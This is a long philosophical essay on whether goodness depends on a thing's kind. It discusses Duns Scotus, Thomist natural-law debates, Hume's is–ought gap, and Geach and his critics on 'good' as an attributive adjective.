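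This is a good argument that we have a general notion of goodness, but not that anything is good absolutely. If the police tell me that a suspect is somebody's brother, I can be certain of this without knowing whose. "Brother" means the same in every family, but nobody can be a brother without being the brother of someone. Similarly, the woman may be certain that the thing in the post is good of its kind, or good for someone, without knowing the kind or the person. Unlike the English philosopher G. E. Moore in 1903, Scotus is not arguing that "good" names a simple property.

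### How far Scotus applied this to goodness

Duns Scotus argues at length about being, and he uses wisdom and will as his main examples of other concepts that apply to God and creatures alike. He says less about goodness, but he does hold that we get a concept of good from creatures and can combine it with the concepts of "highest" and "act" to think of God as the highest good.

Duns Scotus is more explicit when he discusses a passage in which Augustine advises his readers to set aside this good and that good and to see the good itself. Scotus replies that we can understand "the good itself" as a universal that covers all goods, as a genus covers its species. If we add that this good depends on nothing else, we narrow the common concept to God. He also rejects the idea that our concept of good in God is altogether different from our concept of good in creatures.

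Scotus extends univocity to goodness, at least between God and creatures. A concept broad enough for both should cover oaks and wolves as well. But he insists that God and creatures share only the concept and have no reality in common, so he isn't committed to a Form that all good things share in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his univocal concepts to a concept of whiteness that leaves out its intensity. Every actual white thing has a particular intensity of whiteness, but we can think of whiteness without thinking of a particular intensity.

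His confidence in univocity also varied. According to the encyclopedia, he wrote early in his career that "being" was equivocal for logicians and analogical for metaphysicians. Near the end of his life, he said that whether the concept of being was analogical or univocal did not matter for the question he was then discussing.

Duns Scotus also thinks that a univocal word can apply to some things before others. He points out that the species in a genus can be ordered, with one of them first, even though the name of the genus means the same for all of them. If he is right, Aquinas cannot prove that "good" has several senses merely by showing that it applies chiefly to the virtuous, then to the pleasant, and last to the useful.

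Scotus also argues from comparisons. He thinks that when we call one thing more perfect than another, we must be able to answer the question "a more perfect what?" A man may be a more perfect animal than a donkey, but not a more perfect man. Aristotle observed that we cannot ask whether a pen is sharper than a wine or a musical note, because "sharp" has a different sense for each. If "good" were like that, we could not say that one kind of creature was better than another. Thomists do say this, so they need some notion of goodness or perfection that applies to both kinds.

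Scotus goes beyond comparing creatures and holds that some qualities, which he calls pure perfections, are better than anything incompatible with them. Wisdom is one example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that if a dog can't be wise, it would be better for it to be something else that could become wise.

This contradicts the idea that a dog's form settles everything about its good, since nobody thinks wisdom is due to dogs. But it is hard to see how the change could be better for the dog, which would no longer exist. It makes more sense to say only that wisdom is a greater perfection than anything dogs have. Aquinas could agree with that and still deny that a dog lacks anything it ought to have.

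### Does an analogy need a common core?

Modern critics of Thomism have made a demand similar to Scotus's. The philosopher Kai Nielsen argued, against Thomist accounts of religious language, that an analogical word must have a common, univocal core of meaning. Clarke (1976) defended the Thomist view against him in *Analogy and the Meaningfulness of Language about God*, and noted that Scotus and the later Franciscan William of Ockham had raised the same objection.

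Cajetan's followers can reply that the goodness of oaks and that of wolves are alike only in proportion, and that this likeness doesn't require a common feature. Alston discusses an objection to this reply in *Aquinas on Theological Predication*. If two relations are alike, we should be able to say in what respect, and a word for just that respect would be univocal. For example, a computer "remembers" data somewhat as a person remembers a name, perhaps in that both store information and later retrieve it. Thomists answer that in some cases, including "being", we cannot isolate a wholly common feature from the likeness. Alston calls this thesis highly controversial.

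The mathematical examples that inspired the theory support Scotus's view. Six is to three as eight is to four because six is double three and eight is double four, and "double" means the same both times. If acorns stood in exactly the same relation to oaks as cubs do to wolves, a word for that relation would be univocal too. So Thomists have to say that the relations are only similar.

Clarke agrees that proportion alone is not enough, and says that Aquinas quietly stopped relying on it after *De Veritate*. He also accepts that an analogical word has a common core of meaning, but denies that the core is univocal, because he thinks the similarity itself varies from case to case.

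Clarke's example is knowledge, which Aquinas described as possessing the form of another thing. A dog that sees a typewriter has an image of its shape, while a person who understands the typewriter grasps how it works. Clarke argues that saying both "possess" its form doesn't help, because possessing an image is as different from possessing an insight as seeing is from understanding. He thinks we can only go through examples until we see the point, and that "goodness" works the same way.

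Clarke is right that things can be alike without having a separate part in common. Red resembles orange, but we cannot remove their differences and examine what is left. Yet "coloured" applies to both in the same sense. So the concept of goodness could be univocal even if we cannot isolate the likeness among good things and can learn it only from examples.

Thomists also face a difficulty if the concept does change, because it becomes harder to reason from one kind of thing to another. Suppose we learn from plants that whatever stunts a living thing is bad for it. We then notice that loneliness stunts children and conclude that it is bad for them. The conclusion follows if "stunts" and "bad" mean the same for plants and children. If the meanings are only similar, our experience with plants gives us a reason to suspect that loneliness is bad for children, but we have to look at children to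 find out.

Duns Scotus made the corresponding point about God. If "wise" has a wholly different meaning when applied to God, he argued, then we have no more reason to conclude from creatures that God is wise than that God is a stone.

Aquinas thought that analogical words were good enough for proofs, and Clarke says that they have enough unity to function in logic much as univocal words do. This is close to what Scotus meant by "univocal", but Clarke believes that the disagreement is more than verbal, since he and Scotus have different theories of how concepts work in judgements. Still, an inference from oaks to children is valid only if the words keep enough of their meaning, which is what Scotus required. If they don't, Thomists can use the lives of plants and animals to suggest conclusions about human beings, but not to prove them.

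### Two inclinations of the will

Even if "good" has one meaning, the moral good might still be whatever completes a human being. Scotus resists this view for a different reason, based on his account of the will.

Scotus took over from Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, the idea that the will has two basic inclinations. According to *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus*, the affection for advantage inclines us to love things as suitable to ourselves, and the affection for justice inclines us to love them for their own sake. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2* defines advantage as our own happiness and perfection, and contrasts Scotus with Aristotle, who held that people do everything for the sake of their own happiness.

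Scotus takes up Anselm's example of an angel whose only desire is for happiness. The angel would pursue its own good as hard as it could, much as a hungry animal goes after food. It could not hold itself back, so nobody could blame it for going too far. Scotus thinks the affection for justice frees the will from this necessity, because that affection can moderate the desire for one's own good.

Suppose a man finds a letter proving that a field he inherited belongs to his neighbour. Nobody else knows about the letter, and he needs the field. A Thomist can say that he should give the field up because justice completes him as a human being, and that this is worth more to him than the field. Scotus can say that he should give it up because it belongs to his neighbour. If that is the reason, the man can know what he ought to do without working out what would complete him. The moral good is then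 distinct from the good of his own nature, even if the two often coincide.

A Thomist could reply that Aquinas also thought good people love others for their own sake, and that loving in this way is part of what completes a human being. She could add that the affection for justice belongs to human nature too, so Scotus still relies on natures. This is right to the extent that human beings can act justly only because they have wills of a certain kind. But human nature may explain why the man can care about what he owes his neighbour without being what makes the field his neighbour's, just as our eyes allow us to see the moon but don't make it round.

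Scotus did not dismiss human nature or self-interest as irrelevant to ethics. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus* points out that he does not say, when discussing natural law, that only selfless motives are moral. *Scotus on Morality and Nature* (2000) describes him as combining the view that morality depends on God's commands with an ethics grounded in human nature. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, notes that Scotus changed Anselm's account, in which one of the two affections comes close to plain egoism and the other to morality.

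Someone could accept Scotus's view of the will without accepting his view of the word "good", or the reverse. We might have a univocal concept of good and still desire everything for the sake of our own completion, or we might be able to love justice for its own sake even if "good" is analogical.

Someone with an affection for justice still needs to know about natures. Loving something for its own sake often means wanting what is good for it, and that depends on what kind of thing it is. If the neighbour had left cattle in the field, the man would have to know what cattle eat to look after them properly. Likewise, if he wants to help the neighbour for the neighbour's sake, he has to know what is good for human beings.

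The Thomist argument therefore still supports its modest conclusion, that we cannot find out what is good for a thing from the notion of good alone and have to learn about things of its kind. Platonists and Scotus can both accept this. The stronger conclusion, that we can have no notion of good apart from the natures of particular things, is false, because the woman with the note has such a notion. And if Scotus is right about the will, Thomists need a further argument to show that what a person morally ought to do depends on what would complete that person.

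## How Thomists disagree about knowing the human good

Thomists agree that human goods depend on human nature, but they disagree about whether a person must know that nature before she can know what is good for her. Both sides appeal to the same short article of the *Summa* on natural law, the moral principles that human reason can know because of what human beings are.

### What Aquinas says about natural law

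In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas asks whether natural law contains many precepts or only one. He begins with reasoning about what is the case, which relies on principles that we can't prove from anything more basic, such as the principle that a whole is greater than its part. He thinks practical reason, which works out what to do, also starts from such principles, and that these are the precepts of natural law.

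Aquinas calls such principles "known per se", or self-evident. A statement is self-evident in itself if its predicate belongs to the notion of its subject, but it is self-evident to a particular person only if she understands the subject. His example is "A man is rational", which is self-evident in itself but not to someone who doesn't know what a man is. Everyone understands wholes and parts, but only the wise see at once that an angel, having no body, does not fill a place.

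The most basic principle of reasoning is that we cannot affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. It rests on the notion of being, which Aquinas thinks is included in everything we grasp. "Good" has the same role in practical reason, because everyone who acts has an end, and an end has the character of a good. The first precept of natural law is therefore that we ought to do and pursue good and avoid evil.

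This precept doesn't tell anyone what is good, just as the principle of non-contradiction doesn't tell anyone whether it is raining. For more definite precepts, Aquinas turns to our natural inclinations. Whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards, he says, reason naturally grasps as good and therefore as something to pursue. He sorts the inclinations into three levels:

- Human beings share with all substances an inclination to stay in existence. Whatever preserves human life or wards off threats to it belongs to natural law on this account.
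- They share with other animals an inclination towards the union of male and female and the upbringing of offspring.
- Because they are rational, they are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society. Natural law therefore includes avoiding ignorance and not offending the people one has to live with.

*Natural law, Aquinas and the Magisterium* (2014) argues that Aquinas never formulates precepts for these inclinations, and that none could follow from the inclination to stay in existence, since a stone stays where it is without trying to. This criticism is a little unfair, because a woman who steps back from a cliff edge does try to stay alive, and Aquinas says that inclinations belong to natural law only so far as reason regulates them. But the critic is right that instinct alone doesn't supply a precept.

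Aquinas clearly connects human goods with human nature in this article, but he doesn't explain how reason gets from an inclination to a good. Perhaps we observe that human beings tend to seek knowledge, and infer that knowledge is good for them. Or perhaps someone who has been curious and found an answer simply sees that knowledge is worth having.

### Why vice is contrary to human nature

In Question 18, which concerns good and bad actions, Aquinas says that what suits a thing's form is good for it, and what goes against the order of its form is bad. The human form is a rational soul, so a human action is good if it accords with reason and bad if it conflicts with it. He compares sex within marriage with adultery. As uses of the power to reproduce, the two acts are of the same kind, and either can produce a child. They differ in kind only in relation to reason, so someone who studied only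 human reproduction could not discover what is wrong with adultery.

Aquinas applies the same idea to character in Question 71 (New Advent's *Vice and sin considered in themselves*). He says vice is contrary to human nature because it is contrary to the order of reason. He considers the objection that most people have vices, so vice can hardly be contrary to their nature. He replies that human beings have a sensory nature as well as a rational one, and that more of them follow their senses than their reason, just as more people begin a task than finish it. So for Aquinas, how most people behave doesn't settle what is natural for them.

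This partly explains why the embezzler's form should require honesty of him and not just cunning. Living by reason involves more than skill in getting what one wants, because reason also grasps which ends are worth having, including life in society with others. But he might steal for years unnoticed and still have plenty of friends.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Aquinas's moral philosophy, the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis regrets that Aquinas is not more explicit about how the first precepts lead to rules such as the one against murder. He thinks the missing step is the principle that we should love our neighbours as ourselves. The goods we grasp are as good in other people's lives as in our own, so the embezzler must also consider his employer's good.

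Question 71 also bears on whether knowledge of human nature has to come first. If vice is unnatural because it is unreasonable, then we have to know whether fraud is unreasonable before we can know whether it is contrary to human nature. We can't learn that from the definition of a human being as a rational animal. This favours the Thomists who begin with practical reason, though their opponents can reply that reason is the standard only because human beings are rational, and that we have to know this to know why fraud is bad for us.

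### The case for beginning with human nature

Several Thomists hold that the precepts of natural law depend on knowing what human beings are. They include Ralph McInerny, Henry Veatch, Anthony Lisska, Edward Feser, David Oderberg and Steven Jensen. They differ on what kind of knowledge is needed. Oderberg stresses that natural law needs a metaphysics of real essences, while Jensen thinks people can begin from an everyday awareness of what their powers are directed towards.

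Their main argument relies on Aquinas's view that a nature includes powers that tend towards some completion. Someone who knows what an acorn is knows that it is on the way to becoming an oak, and so knows something about what would be good for it. Veatch argued in the early 1980s that human nature is like this too. If he is right, we can find the human good within the facts about human beings.

In *Is Ethical Naturalism Possible in Thomas Aquinas?*, Lisska develops the argument in terms of dispositions. He distinguishes the properties a thing has because of its kind from those it merely happens to have. Mixing any acid with a base would produce a salt and water because of what acids and bases are. But even if every chair in a room is blue, being in that room would not make another chair blue. Lisska thinks that human nature consists of dispositions we have because of our kind, and that obligations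 arise from the ends to which these dispositions tend. He also treats the existence of natural kinds as a separate question from the existence of God, so an atheist could accept this much of the theory.

According to Lisska, McInerny called the rival theory "Natural Law without nature". Robert George, an American legal philosopher, defends the theory by distinguishing what makes something good from how we know that it is good. He says that Grisez and Finnis deny only that knowledge of nature comes first. Lisska rejects this defence, but the distinction is sound, as the example of the forester and the sick oak showed. Thomists who begin with human nature therefore need a reason to think that we learn about human goods from the facts that make them good.

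Some Thomists, including McInerny, make Aristotle's function argument central. Aristotle reasoned that if carpenters and shoemakers have characteristic work, then human life as a whole must also have a characteristic activity, which he identified as living by reason. Finnis objects that an activity isn't valuable just because only human beings engage in it. Forging banknotes, for example, isn't valuable, though as far as we know only human beings do it. Finnis adds that Aquinas didn't think rationality was peculiar to human beings, because he believed that angels have it too.

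This is a good objection to relying on what is unique to humans, but not to relying on human nature. Aquinas's list of human goods includes staying alive and bringing up offspring, which we share with other animals.

### The case for beginning with practical reason

Grisez's *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (1965) challenged a then-common interpretation of Aquinas. On that interpretation, a man finds in his conscience the command "Do good and avoid evil" and then consults his nature to see which actions are good. He compares stealing with his essence, sees that it doesn't fit, and deduces that he should avoid stealing.

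Germain Grisez, an American philosopher, argued that Aquinas did not hold this view. Aquinas says there are many self-evident precepts, so they can't all be deductions from one command. He also says that good is to be done and pursued, and the common version leaves out "pursued". Ends such as health and knowledge are things we pursue rather than do, so the first principle covers everything worth aiming at, not just morally good conduct.

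On this reading, even a wicked person uses the first principle. A burglar who plans his route carefully and goes to bed early is pursuing knowledge and health for the sake of his burglary. Grisez says in a later book, *Christian Moral Principles*, that good and bad people alike rely on the principles of practical reasoning when they consider what they might do. They also need moral principles to decide what they ought to do.

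Grisez thinks that we need experience to grasp self-evident principles, and that they are neither innate nor discoverable by analysing words. In his example, a child learns from seeing rusty things that rust is on metal. She has then grasped a self-evident truth about rust, even if she has never heard of oxides. Similarly, *Grisez's Moral Theory* (2022) explains that on his view any rational person can see the value of the basic goods once she has experienced them.

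Inclinations are part of this experience. Grisez points out that nobody could teach us to enjoy geometry if we had no natural curiosity. We can study our curiosity as a psychologist might, and note that answers tend to satisfy it. But when we ask what to do, we treat knowledge as a possible goal, not merely as something that people tend to seek. Grisez concludes that natural law consists of the precepts that reason forms when it takes the objects of these inclinations as ends, and not of human nature or the inclinations themselves.

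Grisez and Finnis went on to develop their own theory, usually called the new natural law theory. *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, from Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism, gives Grisez's list of basic goods, which includes friendship, marriage, knowledge, the enjoyment of beauty, being alive and well, skilful work and play, harmony with God, and consistency in what a person judges, feels and does. Finnis counts seven basic goods. *Self-Evidence in Finnis Reconstruction of Natural Law* (2020) explains that he holds we cannot derive the principles that direct us to these goods from any factual or theoretical claim.

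Finnis also relies on Aquinas's rule that we know a nature through its powers, acts and objects. To understand the human mind, for example, we have to understand what people seek when they ask a question. He concludes that we must grasp goods such as knowledge before we can give an adequate account of human nature.

The rule supports the claim that we must know what people aim at before we can understand their nature, but it doesn't show that we must first know which of their aims are really good. To understand sight, we have to know that its object is colour, but not that seeing colours is good. We might likewise know that people ask questions to find the truth without knowing that truth is worth having. Finnis can reply that the will is different, because people choose things *as* good, and nobody could understand choosing without understanding this. But an observer could know that misers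 choose money as good without agreeing that it is.

Other critics reject the theory's foundations. In *Los presupuestos subyacentes de la crítica de Germain Grisez*, Casanova argues that Grisez's metaphysics of being and good is mistaken and shows the influence of the American pragmatist John Dewey.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Beginning with practical reason is attractive partly because it seems to avoid a problem raised by the philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that moral writers suddenly switch from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses something new, he thought they should explain how it could follow from what they said before.

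The fact that human beings tend to seek knowledge does not by itself show that they ought to seek it. Human beings also tend to overeat when food is plentiful, but it doesn't follow that they ought to overeat.

Finnis accepts that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" but denies that this affects Aquinas. Aquinas says that practical reason's first principles are underived, so he can't have derived them from facts about human nature. Finnis adds that Aquinas sharply distinguishes knowledge of nature from practical knowledge in the prologue to his commentary on Aristotle's *Ethics*. On this view, practical reasoning contains an "ought" from the start and doesn't need to derive one from facts.

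Veatch and Feser answer Hume differently. They say the gap between "is" and "ought" appears only if we have already removed ends from nature, as many early modern philosophers did. For an Aristotelian, "This oak has bad roots" states a fact about the oak. Facts about human nature can likewise include what completes a human being. Lisska replies similarly to Moore, who thought it a fallacy to define goodness in natural terms. If human nature consists of dispositions that tend towards ends, then someone who says that knowledge is good for us isn't adding a value to a bare fact.

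We can put this reply together with Aquinas's first precept:

1. Human beings ought to pursue what is good for them.
2. Whatever completes a human being is good for human beings.
3. Knowledge completes a human being.
4. So human beings ought to pursue knowledge.

Hume's complaint doesn't apply to this argument, because the first premise already contains an "ought". Grisez would object to using Aquinas's precept as a premise. He says the principle of non-contradiction governs all our arguments but rarely appears in them as a premise, and he thinks the first practical principle works the same way. His objection is about how practical reasoning works, not about whether we can get an "ought" from an "is".

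So Hume's gap doesn't favor either side, since both can start from an "ought" they do not derive from facts. Whether a person has a reason to pursue whatever would complete her is a further question. The two sides disagree about how we come to know the third premise and whether we need it.

### How a child learns that knowledge is good

Suppose a girl asks her father why the moon changes shape. He carries an orange around her in a dark room while a lamp lights one side of it, and she sees the bright part grow and shrink. She is delighted and asks about eclipses.

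Finnis describes a case like this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A child asks questions, enjoys getting answers and is disappointed when she gets none. At some point she realises that these answers are all examples of knowledge, something more general that she can go on acquiring. She also realises, often at almost the same moment, that knowledge is good, because it improves her condition or anyone else's. She doesn't infer this from a premise about human nature.

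A Thomist who begins with human nature would describe the same girl differently. She has noticed that minds, her own and other people's, seek the truth and rest when they find it. So she knows something about what human beings are, and from this she understands that knowledge completes them. When she is older, she may be able to explain this by saying that human beings have intellects and that the truth is what an intellect is for.

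Finnis's description is closer to how children think. The girl doesn't first observe human beings and then apply her conclusions to herself. But by his own account she learns that knowledge improves *anyone's* condition, which is something about human beings. He also says her insight requires some understanding of what is possible for her and of what causes what. If knowing a nature takes only familiarity, as with Aristotle's helmsman, she learns about human nature and the human good together. If it takes a definition, she can plainly know that knowledge is good without one.

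The difference matters more when people disagree. Suppose the girl's brother says that knowledge is useful for passing exams and otherwise worthless. Finnis thinks nobody can prove that a basic good is good, but in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) he defends knowledge indirectly. He argues that someone who seriously claims knowledge isn't worth having treats the truth of that claim as worth knowing. But the brother might be arguing only to annoy his sister. Even if he does care about this one truth, it doesn't follow that he should care about the moon.

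His sister could instead tell him that human minds are made for the truth. He might agree and ask why he should care, or he might point out that human minds are also very good at deceiving, daydreaming and bearing grudges. Finnis similarly argues that some inclinations are natural, in the sense that many people have them, but have no intelligible good as their object. Many small children, for example, enjoy knocking down other children's towers. If we have to know which objects are good before we can say which inclinations belong to human nature in the relevant sense, we can't use human nature to find out what is good.

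Thomists who begin with nature can answer that we sometimes tell what powers are for without asking what is worth doing. An anatomist can tell from the structure of eyes that they are for seeing, without first deciding whether seeing is worthwhile. This is a fair reply for eyes, but it is much harder to show from the structure of the mind that finding the truth is its proper work and bearing grudges is not.

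### Knowledge by inclination and by participation

Some Thomists think both accounts make moral knowledge too much like a conclusion or an axiom of a science. Jacques Maritain, a twentieth-century French Thomist, held that people first know natural law through inclination, by finding that some ways of acting agree with their deepest tendencies and others conflict with them. He thought philosophers put this knowledge into concepts only later.

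Maritain was drawing on a passage later in the *Summa*, where Aquinas says that two people can judge correctly about chastity, one because he has studied ethics and the other because he is chaste. Similarly, when someone proposes dating an invoice a month early, an honest bookkeeper may feel that something is wrong before she can say what. She doesn't consult a theory of human nature, and she doesn't seem to apply a self-evident principle either.

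This describes much everyday moral knowledge well, but a dishonest bookkeeper has settled inclinations too. In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry. He attributes such errors to passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition, which can corrupt a person's reason. We can trust our inclinations only if they are sound, and to check whether they are, we need some other way of knowing what is good.

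Van Dyke, in *A Thomistic Account of Natural Understanding of the Human Good*, reads John Bowlin as giving priority to the will. On this reading, the intellect grasps our last end as good because the will is naturally disposed towards it. Van Dyke objects that, for Aquinas, the will can't move the intellect until the intellect has presented it with something good, at least implicitly. For example, someone can't want to understand eclipses before she has any idea that there is something to understand.

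Van Dyke is equally critical of Finnis. He asks where the mind gets its idea of the good, and why that idea should bind us, if practical truth doesn't consist in agreement with anything that already exists. Grisez had said that practical knowledge brings the world into line with the mind, as a builder's plan does. But a plan can be bad, and Van Dyke thinks Finnis leaves a gap between our understanding of real things and our understanding of what to do. Finnis would reply that he does connect the two, since he traces the first practical principle to the real desirability of some things, and not merely to the structure of our minds.

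Van Dyke's own account begins with Aquinas's belief that God created human beings to share in God's understanding and love. Aquinas likewise defines natural law as a rational creature's participation in the eternal law, the wisdom by which God governs everything. According to Van Dyke, we first come to understand the good when real things, and especially people who love us, move us to understand them. A baby begins to grasp, vaguely, that his mother is good long before he can think of friendship as something to pursue. Practical reason starts from such knowledge and directs it towards action.

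Participation in divine wisdom might explain why human minds are fit to recognise what is good. It doesn't by itself settle whether they begin with natures or with goods, since God could have given us either starting point. Van Dyke adds that we understand real people and things before we have practical knowledge. This puts him closer to Thomists who begin with nature, except that the baby starts with his mother and not with human nature in general. The theory also depends on God's existence, which Aquinas thought was provable by reason but not self-evident. Anyone who doubts that God exists would need another explanation of why we can trust our first grasp of the good.

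### Where knowledge of natures comes in

Grisez and Finnis accept that natures ground moral truths. For example, knowledge would not be good for human beings if they had no minds, even if it were desirable for angels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* similarly reads Aquinas as holding that our common nature makes the human good what it is, but that we show a basic knowledge of this good in the way we are already directed towards various goods, and can put that knowledge into words by reflecting on what we do.

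If this is right, a person can know that knowledge and friendship are good before she has an account of human nature, even though goodness depends on form. The last step of the argument from form, that knowing a thing's goodness requires knowing its form, is then true only in the modest sense that she must be familiar with human life, and living a human life is enough to make her so.

She would still benefit from a fuller knowledge of human nature. She may know from experience that friendship is good but not know how much company a newborn needs, or whether an old man who has stopped seeing his friends is content or ill. Aquinas says that people discovered many virtuous ways of acting through reasoned inquiry, because nature does not incline us to them at first.

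Grisez's starting point is also limited, because our own inclinations can help us learn only what is good for creatures like ourselves. We have to study how oaks and wolves live to learn that producing acorns is part of an oak's good or that wolves need a pack, even if we came to know our own good in another way.

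## Geach, Foot and Thompson on being good of a kind

Several twentieth-century philosophers defended the idea that a thing's goodness depends on its kind, but they did not rely on Aquinas's metaphysics. They began with how the word "good" combines with nouns. Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that we can't judge whether a thing is good unless we have in mind what kind of thing it is. Foot later extended this idea to roots, wolves and the human will, using Thompson's account of how we describe living things.

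### Geach's test for attributive adjectives

If something is a red book, then it is red and it is a book. Geach, an English logician, calls "red" a predicative adjective because the description splits up in this way. "Big flea" doesn't split up like this. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls adjectives like "big", which depend on the noun they go with, attributive.

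"Forged" is attributive too, since a forged banknote isn't a banknote. Geach thinks "bad" is a little like "forged", because we can't assume that a bad thing will do what things of its kind do. Food supports life, but bad food may not.

To show that "good" is attributive, Geach imagines a distant car. I can see that something is red but can't make out what it is. My colour-blind friend, who has sharper eyes, can see that it is a car. Between us we know that it is a red car. We could not discover that it is a good car by one of us finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car.

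Geach concludes that a thing can only be good or bad as something, such as a car or a burglar, and never "just good or bad". If I overhear someone say "Seggie is good", I won't understand her unless I know whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream. Nouns such as "thing" and "event" are too empty to help. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him, but Geach thinks it is senseless to ask whether it was a good event. He would presumably also think it senseless to ask whether it is good that tapeworms exist.

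Geach had two groups of opponents. Moore and other non-naturalists thought that "good", in its most important use, names a single non-natural property. Geach replied that nobody had explained what a non-natural property is. R. M. Hare and other Oxford philosophers noticed that good knives and good stomachs have very different features, and inferred that we use "good" mainly to recommend things. But we can call a man a good burglar without recommending him. Nieswandt (2018) also observes in *Grammar and Function* that small fleas and small cars differ in size, yet nobody infers that "This is a small car" is not an assertion.

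Geach compares "good" to "square of". We square two by multiplying it by two and three by multiplying it by three, so the multiplier changes with the number. But "square of" isn't ambiguous, and every number has a definite square. Likewise, no one description fits everything we call good, but once we know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, people's tastes don't decide which hygrometers are good.

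Geach admits that getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder. He thinks it can be done but doesn't attempt it. The result would interest us, he explains, because everyone has to choose how to act, whereas many people never need to choose a hygrometer.

### Thomson and Kraut on absolute goodness

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson stated Geach's test more precisely in her book *Normativity* (2008). A red book that is also a present is a red present, but a good tennis player who also plays chess may be terrible at chess. Thomson inferred that good things do not all share a property of being good, just as big fleas and big elephants do not share a property of bigness. She imagines a grocer who points to a melon and says, "That one's good." We would be astonished if he then said he had no idea whether it was a good melon, and meant only that it was a good thing.

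The word "famous" raises a problem for this argument. It fails Thomson's test, because a famous stamp collector who plays chess need not be famous for his chess. Yet Muhammad Ali was simply famous, so some things may be simply good even though "good" also fails the test.

Thomson replied that we know what it is to be simply famous (it is to be well known), whereas nobody has told us what it is to be simply good. Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, agree with her conclusion but not with this reply. Moore thought goodness could not be analysed, and we may be unable to analyse truth or existence either, but nobody thinks the words "truth" and "existence" are meaningless.

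Richard Kraut also rejects absolute goodness in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), but he doesn't think grammar can settle the question. He argues that absolute goodness gives us no reasons. Suppose a child has burned her hand. The pain is bad for her, and that is why we should cool the burn. If the pain were also bad absolutely, we would have a second reason to cool it, and we would be counting the same pain twice. Kraut also thinks it would be strangely impersonal to relieve the child's pain because that leaves less that is bad in the universe.

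This argument is persuasive when something is good or bad for someone, but less so when nobody benefits. Some people think a cave full of crystals is worth leaving intact even if no one will ever see it. They aren't counting anything twice, because they don't claim the crystals are good for anybody. Kraut would say they have no reason to preserve the cave, and they would probably disagree.

### Missiles, chess players and plain goodness

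In *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), Pigden defended talk of absolute goodness. He thinks that moral claims attribute this property to things and that nothing has it, but he argues that we understand such claims perfectly well.

His main example is a nuclear missile. It may be accurate and reliable, and therefore an excellent missile, but many people would still call it bad. They don't mean that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon, so Geach might suggest that they mean a bad artefact. But if we judge artefacts by their efficiency, the missile is a good one. If we don't, the word "artefact", like "event", is too empty to give us a standard for calling it bad.

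Pigden also explains why we can't pool information about the distant car. When "good" comes before a noun, people take it to mean good of that kind, so we would expect pooling to fail even if "good" had another meaning on its own.

Geach argued that if "good" had two unrelated senses, like "bank", it would be a remarkable coincidence that the Greek word for it has the same two. Pigden answers that the senses are related, because in both cases a good thing meets certain requirements. A good fly-spray does what we require of fly-sprays, which is to kill flies without harming people. Something is absolutely good if it meets a requirement on things in general, so that it ought to exist. A requirement that nobody makes may be as puzzling as absolute goodness, but Pigden has shown how one word could have both uses without a coincidence.

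Almotahari and Hosein tried to repair Geach's argument so that it no longer assumes that "good" always depends on a noun. We can put their argument like this:

1. If there is a property of being just good, we can think about it.
2. If we can think about it, we can express it by calling something good, as in "Pleasure is good".
3. If we can express it in that way, we can also express it with "good" before a noun, as in "Pleasure is a good sensation".
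4. But "good" before a noun never expresses it.
5. So there is no property of being just good.

They support the fourth step by comparing "good" with "famous". Suppose Roger Federer plays chess as a hobby. Someone could say of him, "That man is a famous chess player, though of course he isn't famous for his chess." The remark is odd, but we can understand it to mean that he is famous and plays chess. However, it sounds contradictory to say that Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, was a good chess player but wasn't good as a chess player.

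The third step is more doubtful. "The secretary is present" means that she is in the room, but "She is the present secretary" means only that she holds the post now. So an adjective can lose one of its meanings when we move it in front of a noun. "Famous" keeps its meaning, but "good" may not, and Pigden had already suggested that it doesn't.

Almotahari and Hosein direct their argument against consequentialists, who hold that we ought to bring about as much good as possible. Some consequentialists speak of good states of affairs instead of calling anything just good. Almotahari and Hosein reply that "state of affairs" doesn't supply a standard. One tennis player can be more famous than another as a tennis player, but it makes no sense to call him more famous as an object.

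### Does "God is good" make sense?

Eric Wiland applied Geach's thesis to God in a 2018 article on the problem of evil. Peters (2026) reconstructs his reasoning in *Geach Is Right, but God Is Good*. If Geach is right, a thing can be good only as a member of some kind. But many theologians, including Aquinas, hold that God doesn't belong to any kind. It seems to follow that "God is good" is nonsense.

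Wiland saw an advantage in this. People often argue that a good God would prevent avoidable suffering, so the suffering we see is evidence that there is no such God. If "God is good" makes no sense, neither does this argument. Wiland thought believers could still say that God is free of defects. But as Peters points out, "defective" seems to be attributive too, so that statement would have the same problem.

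Peters replies that Geach said only that "good" needs a noun, not that the noun must name a kind. In "God is good", the noun is "God", and the sentence means that God is good in the way proper to God. Peters uses Aquinas to explain this. Socrates's human nature limits him to existing, and so to being good, in a human way. God's nature doesn't limit God's existence at all, so God's goodness isn't the goodness of a kind.

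This reply is harder to make than it looks, because Geach didn't think every noun supplies a standard. He rejected "event" for that reason, and he thought "Seggie is good" makes sense because the name goes with a common noun such as "man". So anyone defending "God is good" also has to explain how God's nature can supply a standard even though God belongs to no kind. Aquinas's metaphysics may provide an explanation, but Geach meant his argument to work without it.

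### Why "man" is not like "cobbler"

Even if "good" were always attributive, we might not learn anything about morality from that. Pigden points out that we can't understand the word "cobbler" without knowing that cobblers are supposed to mend shoes, so we know roughly what a good cobbler is like. But we can understand what human beings are without thinking that they are supposed to do anything.

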